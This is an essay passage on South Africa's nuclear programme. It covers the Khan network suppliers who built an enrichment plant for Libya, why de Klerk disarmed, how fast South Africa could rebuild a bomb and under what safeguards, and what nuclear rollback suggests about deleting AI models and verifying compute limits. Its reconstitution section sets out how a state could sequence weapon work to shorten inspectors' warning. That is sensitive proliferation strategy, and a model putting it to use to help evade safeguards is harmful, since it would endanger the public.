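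The suppliers' foreign business began before South Africa's programme ended. In their charge sheet, as described in the Mail & Guardian's *SA's nuclear bazaar* (2006), prosecutors alleged that Geiges asked Meyer in the late 1980s to build part of an enrichment plant for an unnamed client, which turned out to be Pakistan. They also alleged that Wisser sold flow meters to India, Pakistan's rival. If this is right, de Klerk's decision to disarm can't have pushed these men into the trade. UCOR's contracts had already dried up in the mid-1980s, when it finished building its plants.

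### A plant for Libya

In 1999 Wisser met Lerch and Buhary Syed Abu Tahir in Dubai. Tahir, who handled Khan's dealings with Libya, wanted somebody to make pipework and offered a commission of about $1 million. Wisser, who was going through an expensive divorce, recruited Meyer.

Over the next three years Tradefin built the system that would feed uranium gas into Libya's centrifuges, connect them and draw off the product. It stood two storeys high and weighed about 200 tonnes. It was to serve 5,832 centrifuges according to the charge sheet, but 1,000 according to the Los Angeles Times. Wisser and Geiges maintained they had thought it was for purifying water. Meyer admitted he knew it was for a nuclear plant, though his lawyer said he didn't know which country had ordered it.

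The designs came from Pakistan, in a stack of paper about half a metre high that Meyer called "the beast". They were so poor that Wisser lent him Geiges to improve them. Khan's network already had the explicit knowledge and came to South Africa for people who could turn bad drawings into a working plant. South Africa's own two enrichment plants had not used centrifuges, so the useful experience was probably with pumps, valves and pipes for uranium gas in general. Tradefin was also supposed to make the centrifuges' spinning cylinders and received a special lathe to do so, but it could not get the right steel in South Africa. The lathe went back to Dubai in December 2001, and the network had the centrifuge parts made in Malaysia.

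In October 2003 American and Italian authorities stopped a ship, the BBC China, that was carrying some of those parts to Libya. Libya then gave up its weapons programme and informed on its suppliers. Wisser texted Meyer, "The bird must be destroyed, feathers and all". Meyer refused to destroy the plant, which his lawyer said he regarded as a work of art. When police raided Tradefin in September 2004, they found the plant packed in eleven shipping containers, along with trunks full of designs and a videotape of Khan's laboratory.

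South Africa's controls had not found any of this. Meyer's lawyer said the plant stood in an open part of the factory where any visitor could see it. Police first looked into Tradefin only after the Americans asked them to in December 2003, and at first found only the paperwork for the lathe. *Conviction of Mr G Wisser for contraventions of nuclear control regulations* (2007), a statement by the council created by the 1993 Act, acknowledged how much information from abroad had helped the case.

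### Suspended sentences

The Act did allow prosecutors to charge the men. Police arrested Meyer the day after the raid, and he agreed to testify in return for the dismissal of the charges against him. On 4 September 2007 Wisser pleaded guilty to seven counts. The National Prosecuting Authority (2007) lists three that concerned Libya, covering the lathe, the plant and the attempt to export it. The other four concerned Pakistan. In 1994 and 1995, soon after the Act came into force, Wisser had made and exported three autoclaves (heated pressure vessels) for Pakistan's weapons programme and forged orders for Leybold equipment.

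Wisser was sentenced to a total of eighteen years in prison, all suspended, and three years of correctional supervision, which an American diplomatic cable published by Scoop describes as house arrest. He also forfeited €2.8 million and 6 million rand. The prosecutor attributed the leniency to Wisser's age, his promise to cooperate and the wish to avoid a long trial, DW reported. The Mail & Guardian had expected the trial to last up to three years and include highly sensitive evidence about the network. The state dropped its charges against Krisch as redundant.

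Geiges, who had cancer, received a suspended thirteen-year sentence in February 2008 after admitting five charges, according to Expatica (2008). He died later that year. The IAEA, which had helped show what Krisch's equipment was for, called the episode a milestone in the investigation of Khan's network. Yet none of the three men went to prison under these agreements, and Wisser's dealings with Pakistan had gone unpunished for more than ten years. Buys fairly concluded that such laws are "necessary, but not sufficient".

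### The line around the survey

Buys acknowledged that Meyer had once worked for UCOR, but did not count him as a member of the weapons programme. The survey also left out Wisser and Geiges. The finding that no weapons employee is known to have sold secrets is therefore compatible with the Khan case, but it depends on whom Buys counted as a weapons employee. He had reason to count only those 400 people, since no one else had worked on the explosives themselves. For a country seeking a bomb, however, getting the HEU is usually harder than designing a crude weapon. The suppliers left out of the survey had gained the experience Libya needed most through paid work for South Africa.

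Kelley suggests that the weapons plant may also have been involved. In 1993 Circle was making samarium–cobalt magnets of a size and strength used in centrifuges, and he thinks it had probably been doing so for some time. He writes that this "may have directly benefited" Khan's network. That is possible, but such magnets also have many ordinary uses, South Africa had its own centrifuge project, and Advena was then looking for anything it could sell. Magnets do not appear in any of the seven counts against Wisser. Evidence that some of Circle's magnets had reached Khan would link his network to the workshop that built the bombs, and Buys's reassuring result would need re-examining.

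## Intent and reconstitution: whether South Africa could rebuild, and why it has not

The engineers, the suppliers and the uranium at Pelindaba would be useful to a new weapons programme only if a South African government wanted one. No government since 1989 has shown any sign of wanting one. South Africa may have stayed disarmed because rebuilding would be hard, or because nobody in power has wanted to try.

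### Two states with the same means

Intent is separate from what a state can do, so it doesn't really belong on a list of parts with HEU and machine tools. Suppose two states have the same uranium, factories and engineers, but one dismantled its last nuclear weapon yesterday and the other never wanted any. (The second state's engineers must have learned their skills without building bombs at home, perhaps by working abroad.) Inspectors who checked everything in both states would write identical reports, and if both governments decided today to build a bomb, they would finish on the same day.

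Most people would still worry more about the first state. Its leaders have shown that they will build nuclear weapons, and its officials know how to keep a programme secret. One could also argue the opposite, since the first state has tried the weapons and decided against them, while nobody knows what the second would do if an enemy threatened it. Both arguments are about how likely a government is to decide to build a bomb. The risk in any year is roughly

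p × s

where p is the chance that the government decides to build one and s is the chance that it then succeeds before anyone stops it. Suppose that s is a half for both states, and that p is 2 per cent for the first and 0.2 per cent for the second. The risks are then 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Diluting the uranium would lower s, while peace with the neighbours would lower p.

Intent and capability are independent only in the short run. A government that wants to keep the option of building nuclear weapons will go on paying for laboratories and apprentices, and one that doesn't will stop. After twenty years, the two governments would no longer have the same engineering expertise.

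South Africa came close to testing this in May 1994, when Nelson Mandela's government took over the same ingots, plants and engineers that de Klerk's had controlled the week before. Mandela had already declared that the country must never again let its scientists and engineers produce weapons of mass destruction, according to *Why South Africa Gave Up the Bomb* (Foreign Affairs, 1993), by J. W. de Villiers of the AEC, Roger Jardine of the ANC and the American analyst Mitchell Reiss. Some foreigners were not reassured, and around the end of 1992 press reports abroad suggested that an ANC government would sell the HEU to Cuba and the Palestine Liberation Organization to pay off political debts. The ANC, which had never had a bomb, blamed these stories on the intelligence services of the National Party government, which had built six.

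### Why de Klerk's government disarmed

South Africa's reasons for disarming affect whether it might rebuild, because some last longer than others. If the government gave up the bomb because its enemies had withdrawn, new enemies could prompt a later government to rebuild it. If it wanted to keep the bomb from the ANC, that reason ended when the ANC took power in 1994. *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (Liberman 2001) draws on dozens of interviews with policymakers to examine security, organisational politics and international pressure. Later historians have added documents from South African archives.

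Stumpf and the *Foreign Affairs* essay both put the end of the military threat first among the reasons for disarming. In their view, peace in Angola made the deterrent unnecessary. Möser's *Disarming Apartheid* draws on new archival material and interviews, including one with de Klerk. According to MacKinnon's summary, it reaches a similar conclusion, that the fading of the Cold War threat enabled de Klerk to disarm.

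The timing fits this explanation less well than it seems to. The essay lists the collapse of the Soviet Union among the events that preceded the decision, but that came in December 1991, two years after the government had decided. De Klerk later cited the fall of the Berlin Wall in November 1989, but by Stumpf's account he had told ministers of his plan that September. The foreign ministry was arguing against the bomb even earlier, in September 1988, when Angola had a ceasefire but no settlement. In the memorandum that van Wyk and Möser found, the ministry asked "against whom and how effectively" anyone could use such a weapon in the open spaces of Africa. It also pointed out that nuclear ambiguity had stopped neither the ANC's attacks nor the sanctions.

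De Klerk told Möser that the change in circumstances "robbed those who might have been against my decision" of their arguments. By that account, peace removed the main objection to disarming but was not the motive for it.

### Acceptance abroad

The best-supported motive is the wish to end South Africa's isolation. Stumpf recalls that de Klerk opened the September 1989 meeting by promising to make the country internationally respected again, which would mean legalising the ANC, releasing Mandela, dismantling the arsenal and joining the NPT. The foreign minister, Pik Botha, had urged him to take the same steps. These recollections come from people they portray favourably, but the 1988 memorandum shows that the ministry was already arguing that the country would gain more pride from being a respected member of the international community than from having a bomb.

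South Africa resisted foreign pressure for more than a decade, even though acceptance was attractive. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a book chapter on that pressure, argues convincingly that South Africa's leaders expected to be punished whether or not they signed the NPT, because other governments were punishing the country for apartheid and its nuclear programme together. The title comes from André Buys, who later wrote the survey. He recalled thinking that a country that was going to be punished anyway might as well be guilty.

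The chapter cites an estimate that financial sanctions alone cost South Africa between $15 billion and $27 billion. But in 1986 an American envoy told Pik Botha that relief from the broader sanctions would depend on political reform at home. The chapter also quotes Liberman's judgement that anti-apartheid feeling would have made it difficult for any American president to restore nuclear cooperation, even if South Africa had joined the treaty.

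De Klerk gave way on apartheid and nuclear weapons at the same time, so he could expect something in return. On 10 July 1991, the day South Africa joined the NPT, President George H. W. Bush lifted the main American sanctions. The shared date is weaker evidence of a reward for disarming than it looks, because all five legal conditions for lifting the sanctions concerned apartheid.

The government wanted to be accepted without admitting that it had built nuclear weapons. In November 1989 AEC officials warned that even a three-year clean-up of the Y-Plant would probably leave traces of weapon-grade uranium for inspectors to find. They proposed admitting to the uranium but not to the bombs. "Manufacture of weapons however need never be admitted", a foreign ministry official wrote in his summary of the meeting, and de Klerk accepted the plan. South African officials later said they had stayed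 silent because they feared being treated like Iraq, and the *Foreign Affairs* essay gives this as a reason for the expert committee's advice in November 1989. But the inspections in Iraq did not begin until 1991, so this fear can't explain the original plan, though it may explain why the government kept to it.

### Money and the weapons' defenders

Cost is the weakest of the usual explanations for why South Africa ended the programme. In September 1985, when foreign creditors were calling in their loans, ministers reviewed the programme, kept it, and approved 36 million rand for weapons facilities, three or four times its annual budget in the early 1980s. Since the government kept the programme during a financial crisis, cost is unlikely to have persuaded it to stop four years later.

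The ANC suspected that the official figures hid much of the spending on weapons. The AEC's budget peaked at 980 million rand a year, which the ANC thought was too much for peaceful work alone. If the ANC was right, cost deserves more weight as a reason for giving up the bombs. But giving them up did not end the spending on enrichment, since the semi-commercial plant ran until 1995.

Money may have mattered indirectly. Van Wyk and Möser report that Armscor, which had wanted to develop nuclear weapons further in 1988, had lost its commitment to them by 1989 because satellites and conventional missiles seemed to have better prospects. P. W. Botha, who had kept nuclear policy largely to himself and his generals, had a stroke in January 1989, and the foreign ministry had gained influence by negotiating the Angolan settlement. The bomb's defenders were therefore weak when de Klerk took office,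 and he remembered nobody arguing forcefully against him.

In *South Africa's Nuclear Decisions*, Purkitt and Burgess (2002) criticised Liberman for leaving out political psychology. The contrast between the two presidents offers some support for their criticism. Botha reaffirmed the programme during a crisis, while de Klerk moved to end it within weeks of taking office and later said he had always thought such a bomb meaningless in a "bush war". But de Klerk also governed in easier circumstances, so the contrast can't show how much his character contributed to the decision to end the programme.

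### Keeping the bomb from a majority government

The sources disagree most about whether white leaders disarmed so that a black government would not inherit the bomb. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty* treats this as the main cause. Niel Barnard, who headed the National Intelligence Service, worried about Mandela's closeness to the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi and called the prospect of an ANC bomb "an important reason for dismantling the nuclear arsenal". De Klerk never gave this reason. Stumpf denied that it was a factor, but added that handing over bombs would have complicated an already difficult transfer of power, which is nearly the same motive.

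MacKinnon reports that Möser found no support for this explanation in the archives or in his interviews. That is surprising, because the article Möser wrote with van Wyk cites a foreign ministry note from November 1989. According to the note, the AEC wanted South Africa to join the NPT soon in view of a possible ANC takeover. Both can be true if Möser meant that nothing ties de Klerk himself to this motive, though some senior officials clearly had it. De Klerk's silence is weak evidence either way, since few politicians would volunteer such a reason.

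The government's handling of the uranium is better evidence. If its main fear had been an ANC with nuclear weapons, it would have had good reason to get the HEU out of the country before the 1994 election. There were reports that the AEC was trying to sell it abroad, and the ANC warned foreign governments not to buy it without the ANC's approval. But in July 1993 Stumpf assured the ANC that the AEC would not sell during the transition. The AEC estimated that a sale would bring in 15 million rand, while making medical isotopes from the HEU would bring in 400 to 500 million over ten years. So the white government left its successor the HEU, the hardest part of a bomb to make. It may still have been unwilling to hand over finished weapons, which is a milder version of the same explanation.

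The evidence suggests that de Klerk disarmed mainly to regain acceptance abroad, that peace in Angola made disarmament politically easy, and that the coming end of white rule made it urgent for some of his officials. Stumpf concluded from the programme that a country may give up the bomb once the threat that led to it, real or imagined, has gone. By the same reasoning, South Africa would be most likely to want nuclear weapons again if it faced both a military threat and isolation like that of the 1970s.

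### The way back, with and without the uranium

Kelley thinks South Africa is unlikely to re-create its first bombs, but does not say how long this would take. The original programme's dates give a rough idea.

| Step | Dates | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build the Y-Plant and produce the first HEU | 1971 to January 1978 | About 7 years |
| Produce enough HEU for a device and load it | January 1978 to November 1979 | Almost 2 years |
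| Build the first device, without HEU | 1974 to mid-1977 | About 3 years |
| Build the second device, without HEU | 1978 | A year or less |
| Build Armscor's first prototype | 1979 to 1982 | About 3 years |
| Meet all of Armscor's safety and reliability requirements | 1982 to August 1987 | About 5 more years |

A government starting without HEU would need eight or nine years at this pace. Building the device would not add to that, because engineers could do it while others built the enrichment plant. Even a finished plant takes time to produce HEU. After the accident of August 1979, the Y-Plant was running again by April 1980 but produced no more HEU for another fifteen months.

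A new programme could be faster, since the country now has better technology to choose from and may soon have a commercial plant making HALEU. But the Y-Plant's builders never had to deal with inspectors. A future government would have to build its plant under safeguards or hide it, and either would probably slow the work.

The government already has enough HEU for about four devices of the old design. Using it would let the government skip the steps in the first two rows and save five or six years. The remaining work on a crude device took the Board three years the first time and a year or less the second. Three years is probably the better guide today, because a new team would have to learn much of the work for itself. The staff who answered Buys's survey were 37 on average when they left, so they would now be about 70 or older.

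The order of the work may matter more than the total time it takes. In the 1970s the Board finished its first device before South Africa had any HEU to put in it. A future government could deliberately do the same, spending three years on the non-nuclear parts, which contain nothing that inspectors measure, and taking the ingots from the vault at the end. To plan its inspections, the IAEA assumes that a state with everything else ready could turn HEU metal into bomb components in seven to ten days. An alarm from the vault might then give other countries only a week or two of warning. A government without HEU couldn't leave the uranium until last, because it would first have to spend years building and running an enrichment plant.

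These are rough comparisons with a small programme that was seldom rushed, and they apply only to a crude device, not to one that would have met Armscor's standards.

### Inspectors and treaties

Other countries would have the best chance of stopping such a plan if they noticed the work on the non-nuclear parts. South Africa's 1993 invitation to the IAEA covered any site associated with the old weapons programme. A new programme would probably avoid those sites, and access elsewhere was to be "on a case by case basis". The invitation was also voluntary, so a later government could have withdrawn it. The Additional Protocol of 2002 gave the IAEA a legal right to wider access, and the agency relied on it in reaching its broader conclusion in 2010.

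Until 2004 the agency also kept a special watch on the former weapons facilities and on machine tools and presses that could have made bomb parts. Kelley explains that it stopped because the dispersed equipment was clearly not serving a new weapons programme and the agency could make better use of its inspectors. This seems right for the machines, since a government that wanted a lathe could buy another one, and watching the old ones did little to prevent that. But stopping also ended the only routine monitoring in South Africa aimed at the non-nuclear side of bomb-making, which a government could work on first.

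South Africa has also accepted treaties that go further than the NPT. In June 1995, African negotiators meeting at Pelindaba finished drafting a treaty for a nuclear-weapon-free zone. The treaty took the site's name, which Stumpf translates as "We have concluded discussions". South Africa joined in 1997 according to *South Africa's Nuclear Free Decade* (Cirincione, 2004), or in 1998 according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. The Pelindaba Treaty forbids researching nuclear explosives as well as making them, so it would have prohibited the Board's feasibility study of 1971 to 1974.

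South Africa has also joined the 2017 ban treaty, whose members may not reduce the safeguards they had when the treaty came into force. South Africa therefore could not lawfully drop its Additional Protocol while it remained a member. The test-ban treaty, which it ratified in 1999, matters less, because it is not yet in force and a gun-type bomb doesn't need a test.

A government can withdraw from the Treaty of Pelindaba or the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but each requires a year's notice, while the NPT requires three months. A government willing to cheat would give no notice. But the treaties make the early steps toward a bomb illegal, so colleagues of the people involved, journalists and foreign governments would have a reason to object long before one was built.

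Rearming would probably harm South Africa more politically than legally. At the 1995 conference on the future of the NPT, South African diplomats helped win agreement to extend the treaty indefinitely. In January 2023 South Africa invited delegates from 37 African states to Pretoria and urged them to join the ban treaty. Alvin Botes, the deputy foreign minister, told them that his country's experience had shown that nuclear weapons could not enhance peace and security. A South African government that rearmed would have to disown three decades of its diplomacy. But Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's former president, regretted that Africa had given up such powerful home-grown skills when South Africa disarmed.

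### The accusation about Iran

President Trump's executive order *Addressing Egregious Actions of The Republic of South Africa* (7 February 2025) cut off aid to South Africa and accused it of reviving its relations with Iran "to develop commercial, military, and nuclear arrangements". The order did not explain what the nuclear arrangements were. It also condemned South Africa's land policy and its genocide case against Israel.

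The foreign ministry (DIRCO) replied the next day, in *Government of South Africa notes the USA Executive Order* (2025), that the order's basic premise "lacks factual accuracy". More specific denials followed. In Daily Maverick's *There's no nuclear collaboration between SA and Iran, says Necsa CEO* (2025), Loyiso Tyabashe, Necsa's chief executive, said that Necsa did no work with Iran and had no memorandum of understanding with it. The president's office denied any cooperation with Iran on nuclear power or technology. Chrispin Phiri, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the claim "preposterous" and said that the United States had given no evidence for it. The newspaper asked the State Department for a response but received only an automatic message.

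The denials left some doubt. Phiri did not answer questions about South Africa's other dealings with Iran in energy and defence. Mantashe, by then the minister of mineral and petroleum resources, refused to bar Iran or Russia from bidding for new nuclear power stations. An Iranian bid would be a kind of "nuclear arrangement", but it would be legal in principle and have little to do with rebuilding a bomb.

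The American government's conduct also suggests that it did not at first doubt South Africa's disarmament. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank critical of Pretoria, noted reports from the preceding weeks that the two countries had almost finished renewing their civil nuclear cooperation agreement. The United States is unlikely to have come so close to renewal if it suspected South Africa of building bombs. Its position changed under a new administration that had many other disputes with South Africa.

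In March 2025, the month Washington expelled the South African ambassador, a State Department spokeswoman repeated the accusation. The South African government again asked for evidence, the Mail & Guardian reported. By June 2026 the argument was about diplomacy. When South Africa received Iran's deputy foreign minister, the American ambassador, Brent Bozell, accused it of "actively courting America's adversaries", according to Xinhua's *S. Africa reiterates non-alignment policy, urges U.S. envoy to follow diplomatic channel* (2026). His reported remarks did not mention nuclear dealings. That October, Necsa signed its HALEU agreement, with an American company as the first customer.

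The accusation is therefore only a partial test of whether people still believe in South Africa's disarmament. Washington did not claim that South Africa had kept or rebuilt a weapon, and the IAEA could not settle what it did claim, because inspectors account for nuclear material and can't rule out an understanding between two governments. South Africa could remove one old source of suspicion by publishing how much HEU it has. In 2004, Cirincione complained about the secrecy of that figure and about reports that some of the country's weapons scientists had gone to work in the Middle East.

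Kelley observes that the IAEA does not decide whom other governments trust, and he warns that some may not accept even a successful denuclearization. Such distrust can do harm even when it is unfounded. South Africa's leaders built their bombs partly because they expected punishment whatever they did, and gave them up when they expected a reward. Nobody in Pretoria has suggested rearming because of the accusation, but other governments thinking of giving up nuclear weapons could reasonably ask how long the reward for doing so lasts.

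## Rollback of AI capabilities: which parts of the South African experience carry over

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often look to nuclear arms control for ways to police dangerous systems. Most of their proposals would stop governments and companies from building more powerful AI. A rollback would go further and remove a capability that somebody already has, as South Africa did when it dismantled its bombs.

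An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine what it can do. Training sets the weights, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations training takes. Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it loses one ability, such as answering questions about biological weapons, and keeps the rest.

A government or company could try to roll back an AI capability by deleting the trained model, removing the dangerous ability from it, or withdrawing the computing power and research that would let someone rebuild it.

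### What the proposals would check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examined how the American and Chinese governments could each check that the other was keeping an agreement on AI. Its three goals were to locate the specialised chips that AI needs, confirm that known chips were not running a training job above an agreed size, and confirm that a model submitted for testing was the real one. None of these goals involves getting rid of a model that already exists. Inspectors could start the simplest checks at once by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras, but most of the others needed years of development.

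Later proposals mostly have the same aim. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers rules on large-scale development and use, and sorts the possible checks into layers, some built into the chips, some outside them and some relying on people such as whistleblowers. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, had already made the optimistic case for using such checks to verify compliance with rules on training.

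The fullest draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, where Scher also works and which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. They would also restrict research that makes small runs more powerful. States would have to move any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into monitored buildings. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

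This treaty would be a freeze, since it would let people keep using existing models and leave the chips intact. Scher and colleagues also considered a rollback, in which states would scrap the chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the rules might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the freeze to preserve the safe uses of today's AI.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, deals most directly with reversal, and he is pessimistic about it. He lists fifteen ways governments could lose the power to restrain AI and rates how reversible each one is. He thinks governments could reverse the political influence of AI companies and, with difficulty, the spread of chips. He rates the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of one, and progress in training methods as almost impossible to reverse. "The verifiable deletion of AI model weights is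 an unsolved problem," he writes, so he advises governments to prevent such models from being trained. This admission is more credible because Barnett also works at MIRI, which has an interest in showing that a halt could be verified.

### Weights and devices

Each main part of South Africa's programme has a rough counterpart in AI. The pairings with South Africa are inferences, but some are based on broader comparisons that writers on AI have made with nuclear weapons. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a catalogue of 28 ways to enforce limits on research, makes several of these comparisons.

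| In South Africa | In AI | Basis for the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Devices and their HEU | Model weights | Inference |
| Drawings and technical papers | Code and training methods | Scher cites American secrecy law on weapon designs as a precedent |
| The Y-Plant | Data centres | Baker compares data centres with declared nuclear facilities |
| The uranium-235 balance | Records of computing | Inference, from Scher and Thiergart's "compute accounting" |
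| About 400 weapons staff | AI researchers | Scher compares the search for secret AI research with the search for secret weapons programmes |

The comparison between model weights and nuclear devices is the least encouraging. Each South African device needed about 55 kg of HEU, which the Y-Plant took months or years to make, so inspectors who knew how much HEU existed could calculate the maximum number of bombs. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. They can be copied without using up any material or altering the original.

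A company could delete every copy of a model's weights and still be unable to prove it. Inspectors can check whether the uranium-235 that entered a plant matches what left and what remains, but weights can be copied, so even a perfect record of how a company trained a model would not show whether two copies existed or two hundred. Ordinary training makes the problem worse, because developers spread copies of the weights across many chips and save many intermediate versions, called checkpoints. Tamper-proof logs would not solve it either, since a developer with access to the hardware might extract the weights without leaving an entry.

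A hidden copy is also much closer to being usable than a hidden bomb drawing. Someone with the drawing would still need HEU, a workshop and a team. Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few. The inspectors in South Africa counted an object as destroyed once restoring it was no easier than replacing it, and by that standard a model with one surviving copy has hardly been damaged. If no copy survives, recovering the model means training it again.

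South Africa's experience with records doesn't carry over neatly either. Kelley advised against destroying any evidence until inspectors had analysed it, and the AEC's production logs were useful partly because keeping them didn't mean keeping any uranium. In AI, some of the best evidence is a copy of the model itself. Scher and Thiergart describe a check in which inspectors re-run part of a declared job, and to start from the middle of a training run they would need a checkpoint. A developer that kept its checkpoints for inspectors would be keeping the model, or something close to it.

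### Methods and documents

Training methods are the code, data and practical choices that turn computing power into a good model. As with South Africa's drawings, nobody can calculate how many copies there should be. Scher points out that training secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to protect. He cites as a precedent the American doctrine that treats information about nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment it exists. That doctrine keeps secrets from spreading, but it doesn't make people forget what they already know.

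Much AI research is public, so deleting one company's files would leave most of the field's knowledge in place. But some is private. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that technology specific to each developer produced up to 61-fold differences in the compute needed to reach the same capability. It concludes that such methods spread more slowly than people often assume. Destroying a leading company's methods might therefore make rebuilding considerably harder for an outsider. It would hinder the company's own staff much less, because they would remember what had worked, just as South Africa's engineers could have redone lost drawings.

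### Data centres and the Y-Plant

The nuclear comparison holds up best for physical facilities. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that data centres and their power supplies are visible, and that an agreement could require their owners to hand over usage logs. The largest known data centre, in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips, according to *Trends in AI* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. A handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count new chips there.

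Chips are much easier to disperse than an enrichment plant, though. Smugglers can move them in small lots, and engineers are getting better at training one model across many separate sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than relying on finding secret data centres. To show that its declaration was complete, a state would have to account for chips it had already sold and persuade rivals that its military sites held none. South Africa had only two enrichment plants to account for, and it let inspectors go wherever they asked.

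Epoch AI estimates that a very large data centre takes about two years to build, whereas South Africa needed seven years to get its first HEU from the Y-Plant. Closing data centres would therefore cause a shorter delay than closing an enrichment plant, unless governments also dismantled the chip factories. Owners could also sell the chips from closed data centres, much as Armscor's machine tools went to other factories, and the chips would still work.

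### An account of every operation

Scher and Thiergart describe a method they call compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors verify as much of the register as they can, and the owner then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. Written like the uranium balance, it is

chip-hours available = verified work + verified idle time + unexplained hours

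How accurate the register must be depends on the limit. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s, and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (an assumed figure, a little under half its rated speed). In a year they could perform

100,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 operations

The MIRI treaty would forbid runs above 10^24 operations, which is 0.08 per cent of that total. The whole site could complete a run of that size in about seven hours, and the Memphis data centre could do so in half an hour. To rule out a forbidden run, the accounts would therefore have to cover more than 99.9 per cent of the chips' time. Computers log their own activity far better than the AEC measured its waste, but a cheat would have to falsify only a tiny share of the log. With a limit of 10^26 operations, a forbidden run would take the same site about a month and be much harder to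 hide.

The IAEA's second method in South Africa seems to carry over better to AI. The agency estimated the most the Y-Plant could have produced, regardless of what its managers had recorded. Inspectors could similarly multiply the number of chips by their speed and the time since their delivery to get the most training their owner could have done. If they had found all the chips, they could use this maximum to rule out a second, undeclared large model. It limits the number and size of the models the owner could have trained, but not the number of copies.

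### Researchers and weapons staff

South Africa had 400 weapons staff, while Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate for the number of researchers who matter to advanced AI. The count ranges from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is included. He suggests monitoring them through measures such as interviews, rewards for whistleblowers and resident auditors. *Article IX* of the draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would also place auditors in former AI research organisations. It mentions, as background, a science centre that grew out of the American programme for dismantling Soviet weapons.

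Such measures might reveal a large secret project, but they could hardly show that nobody was working on a small one. Scher cites research which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100s to work out about half of the innovations in two well-known models. He regards a cluster of that size as effectively undetectable. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips and become easier to find. Scher guesses that a ban would cut research on advanced AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

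The labour market would also be very different. South Africa's bomb-builders lost their jobs in a shrinking industry and seem to have had few offers from abroad. Researchers barred from one kind of AI work would have many employers to choose from and would keep using most of their skills. A government would also struggle to hire inspectors who knew as much as the people they inspected. Uppsala University (2026) puts annual pay at $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers in advanced AI, compared with $80,000 to $130,000 for inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies.

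Specialised nuclear skills may fade if nobody practises them for a generation or two. AI research skills are less likely to fade this way, because AI systems are taking over part of the research. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. Expertise that is now lost when researchers retire would then be stored in model weights, which don't age and which anyone who has them can copy.

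### What it would cost to train the model again

If every copy of a model really were gone, the remaining protection would be the cost of making another. That cost falls as methods improve. If a model originally took C operations to train, and methods become g times as efficient each year, then matching it after t years takes

C / g^t

For a model that took 10^26 operations and a rate of three times a year, the figure after three years is 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24. Three is the historical rate that Scher and colleagues used in 2025. Recent estimates vary a great deal:

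- Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, averages four earlier measurements and gets about 2.5 times a year.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of about six, the top of the range of two to six in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, offers a best guess of ten, with an 80 per cent chance that the truth lies between 2 and 50.
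- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls.

| Source of the rate | Gain per year | Operations needed after three years | Years until 10^24 is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 5.0 |
| Scher and colleagues | 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.2 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.6 |
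| Epoch AI | 10 times | 1.0 × 10^23 | 2.0 |
| MIRI | 60 times | 4.6 × 10^20 | 1.1 |

Epoch AI's estimate of tenfold a year is probably the best single replacement for the assumed threefold, because it is meant to cover all of training, including the later stages that older estimates leave out. At that rate, the computation needed falls to a thousandth of the original after three years. But the estimate's range runs from 1.25 × 10^25 operations down to 8 × 10^20, so the central figure deserves little confidence. The last column shows how long the treaty's 10^24 limit would keep a legal training run from producing such a model if the treaty's research restrictions failed.

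Chips get cheaper as well. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, performance per dollar rises by 49 per cent a year, or 3.3 times over three years. If the original training had cost a hypothetical $100 million, repeating it three years later would cost about $1.1 million at the threefold annual rate and about $30,000 at the tenfold rate.

A rollback might slow this decline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. If that is right, progress depended heavily on growth in computing power, and withdrawing the chips would remove part of the cause. Tadepalli cites an estimate from the same research that the gains that don't depend on scale are only about 9 per cent a year. At that rate, our model would still need 7.6 × 10^25 operations after three years. The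 research left out better training data, though, which Epoch AI thinks accounts for much of the recent improvement.

The estimate of 60 raises a different doubt. It measures how developers catch up, which seems right for rebuilding a deleted model, but developers who catch up today can often train on the output of the model they are chasing. A thorough deletion would deprive them of that output, though the deletion wouldn't help much if a rival company had a similar model.

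Deleting an AI model, like destroying a bomb component, does not make a new one harder to build, and the cost of building one drops every year. A government that deleted a model but left the chips and the research alone would delay its replacement by a few years at most.

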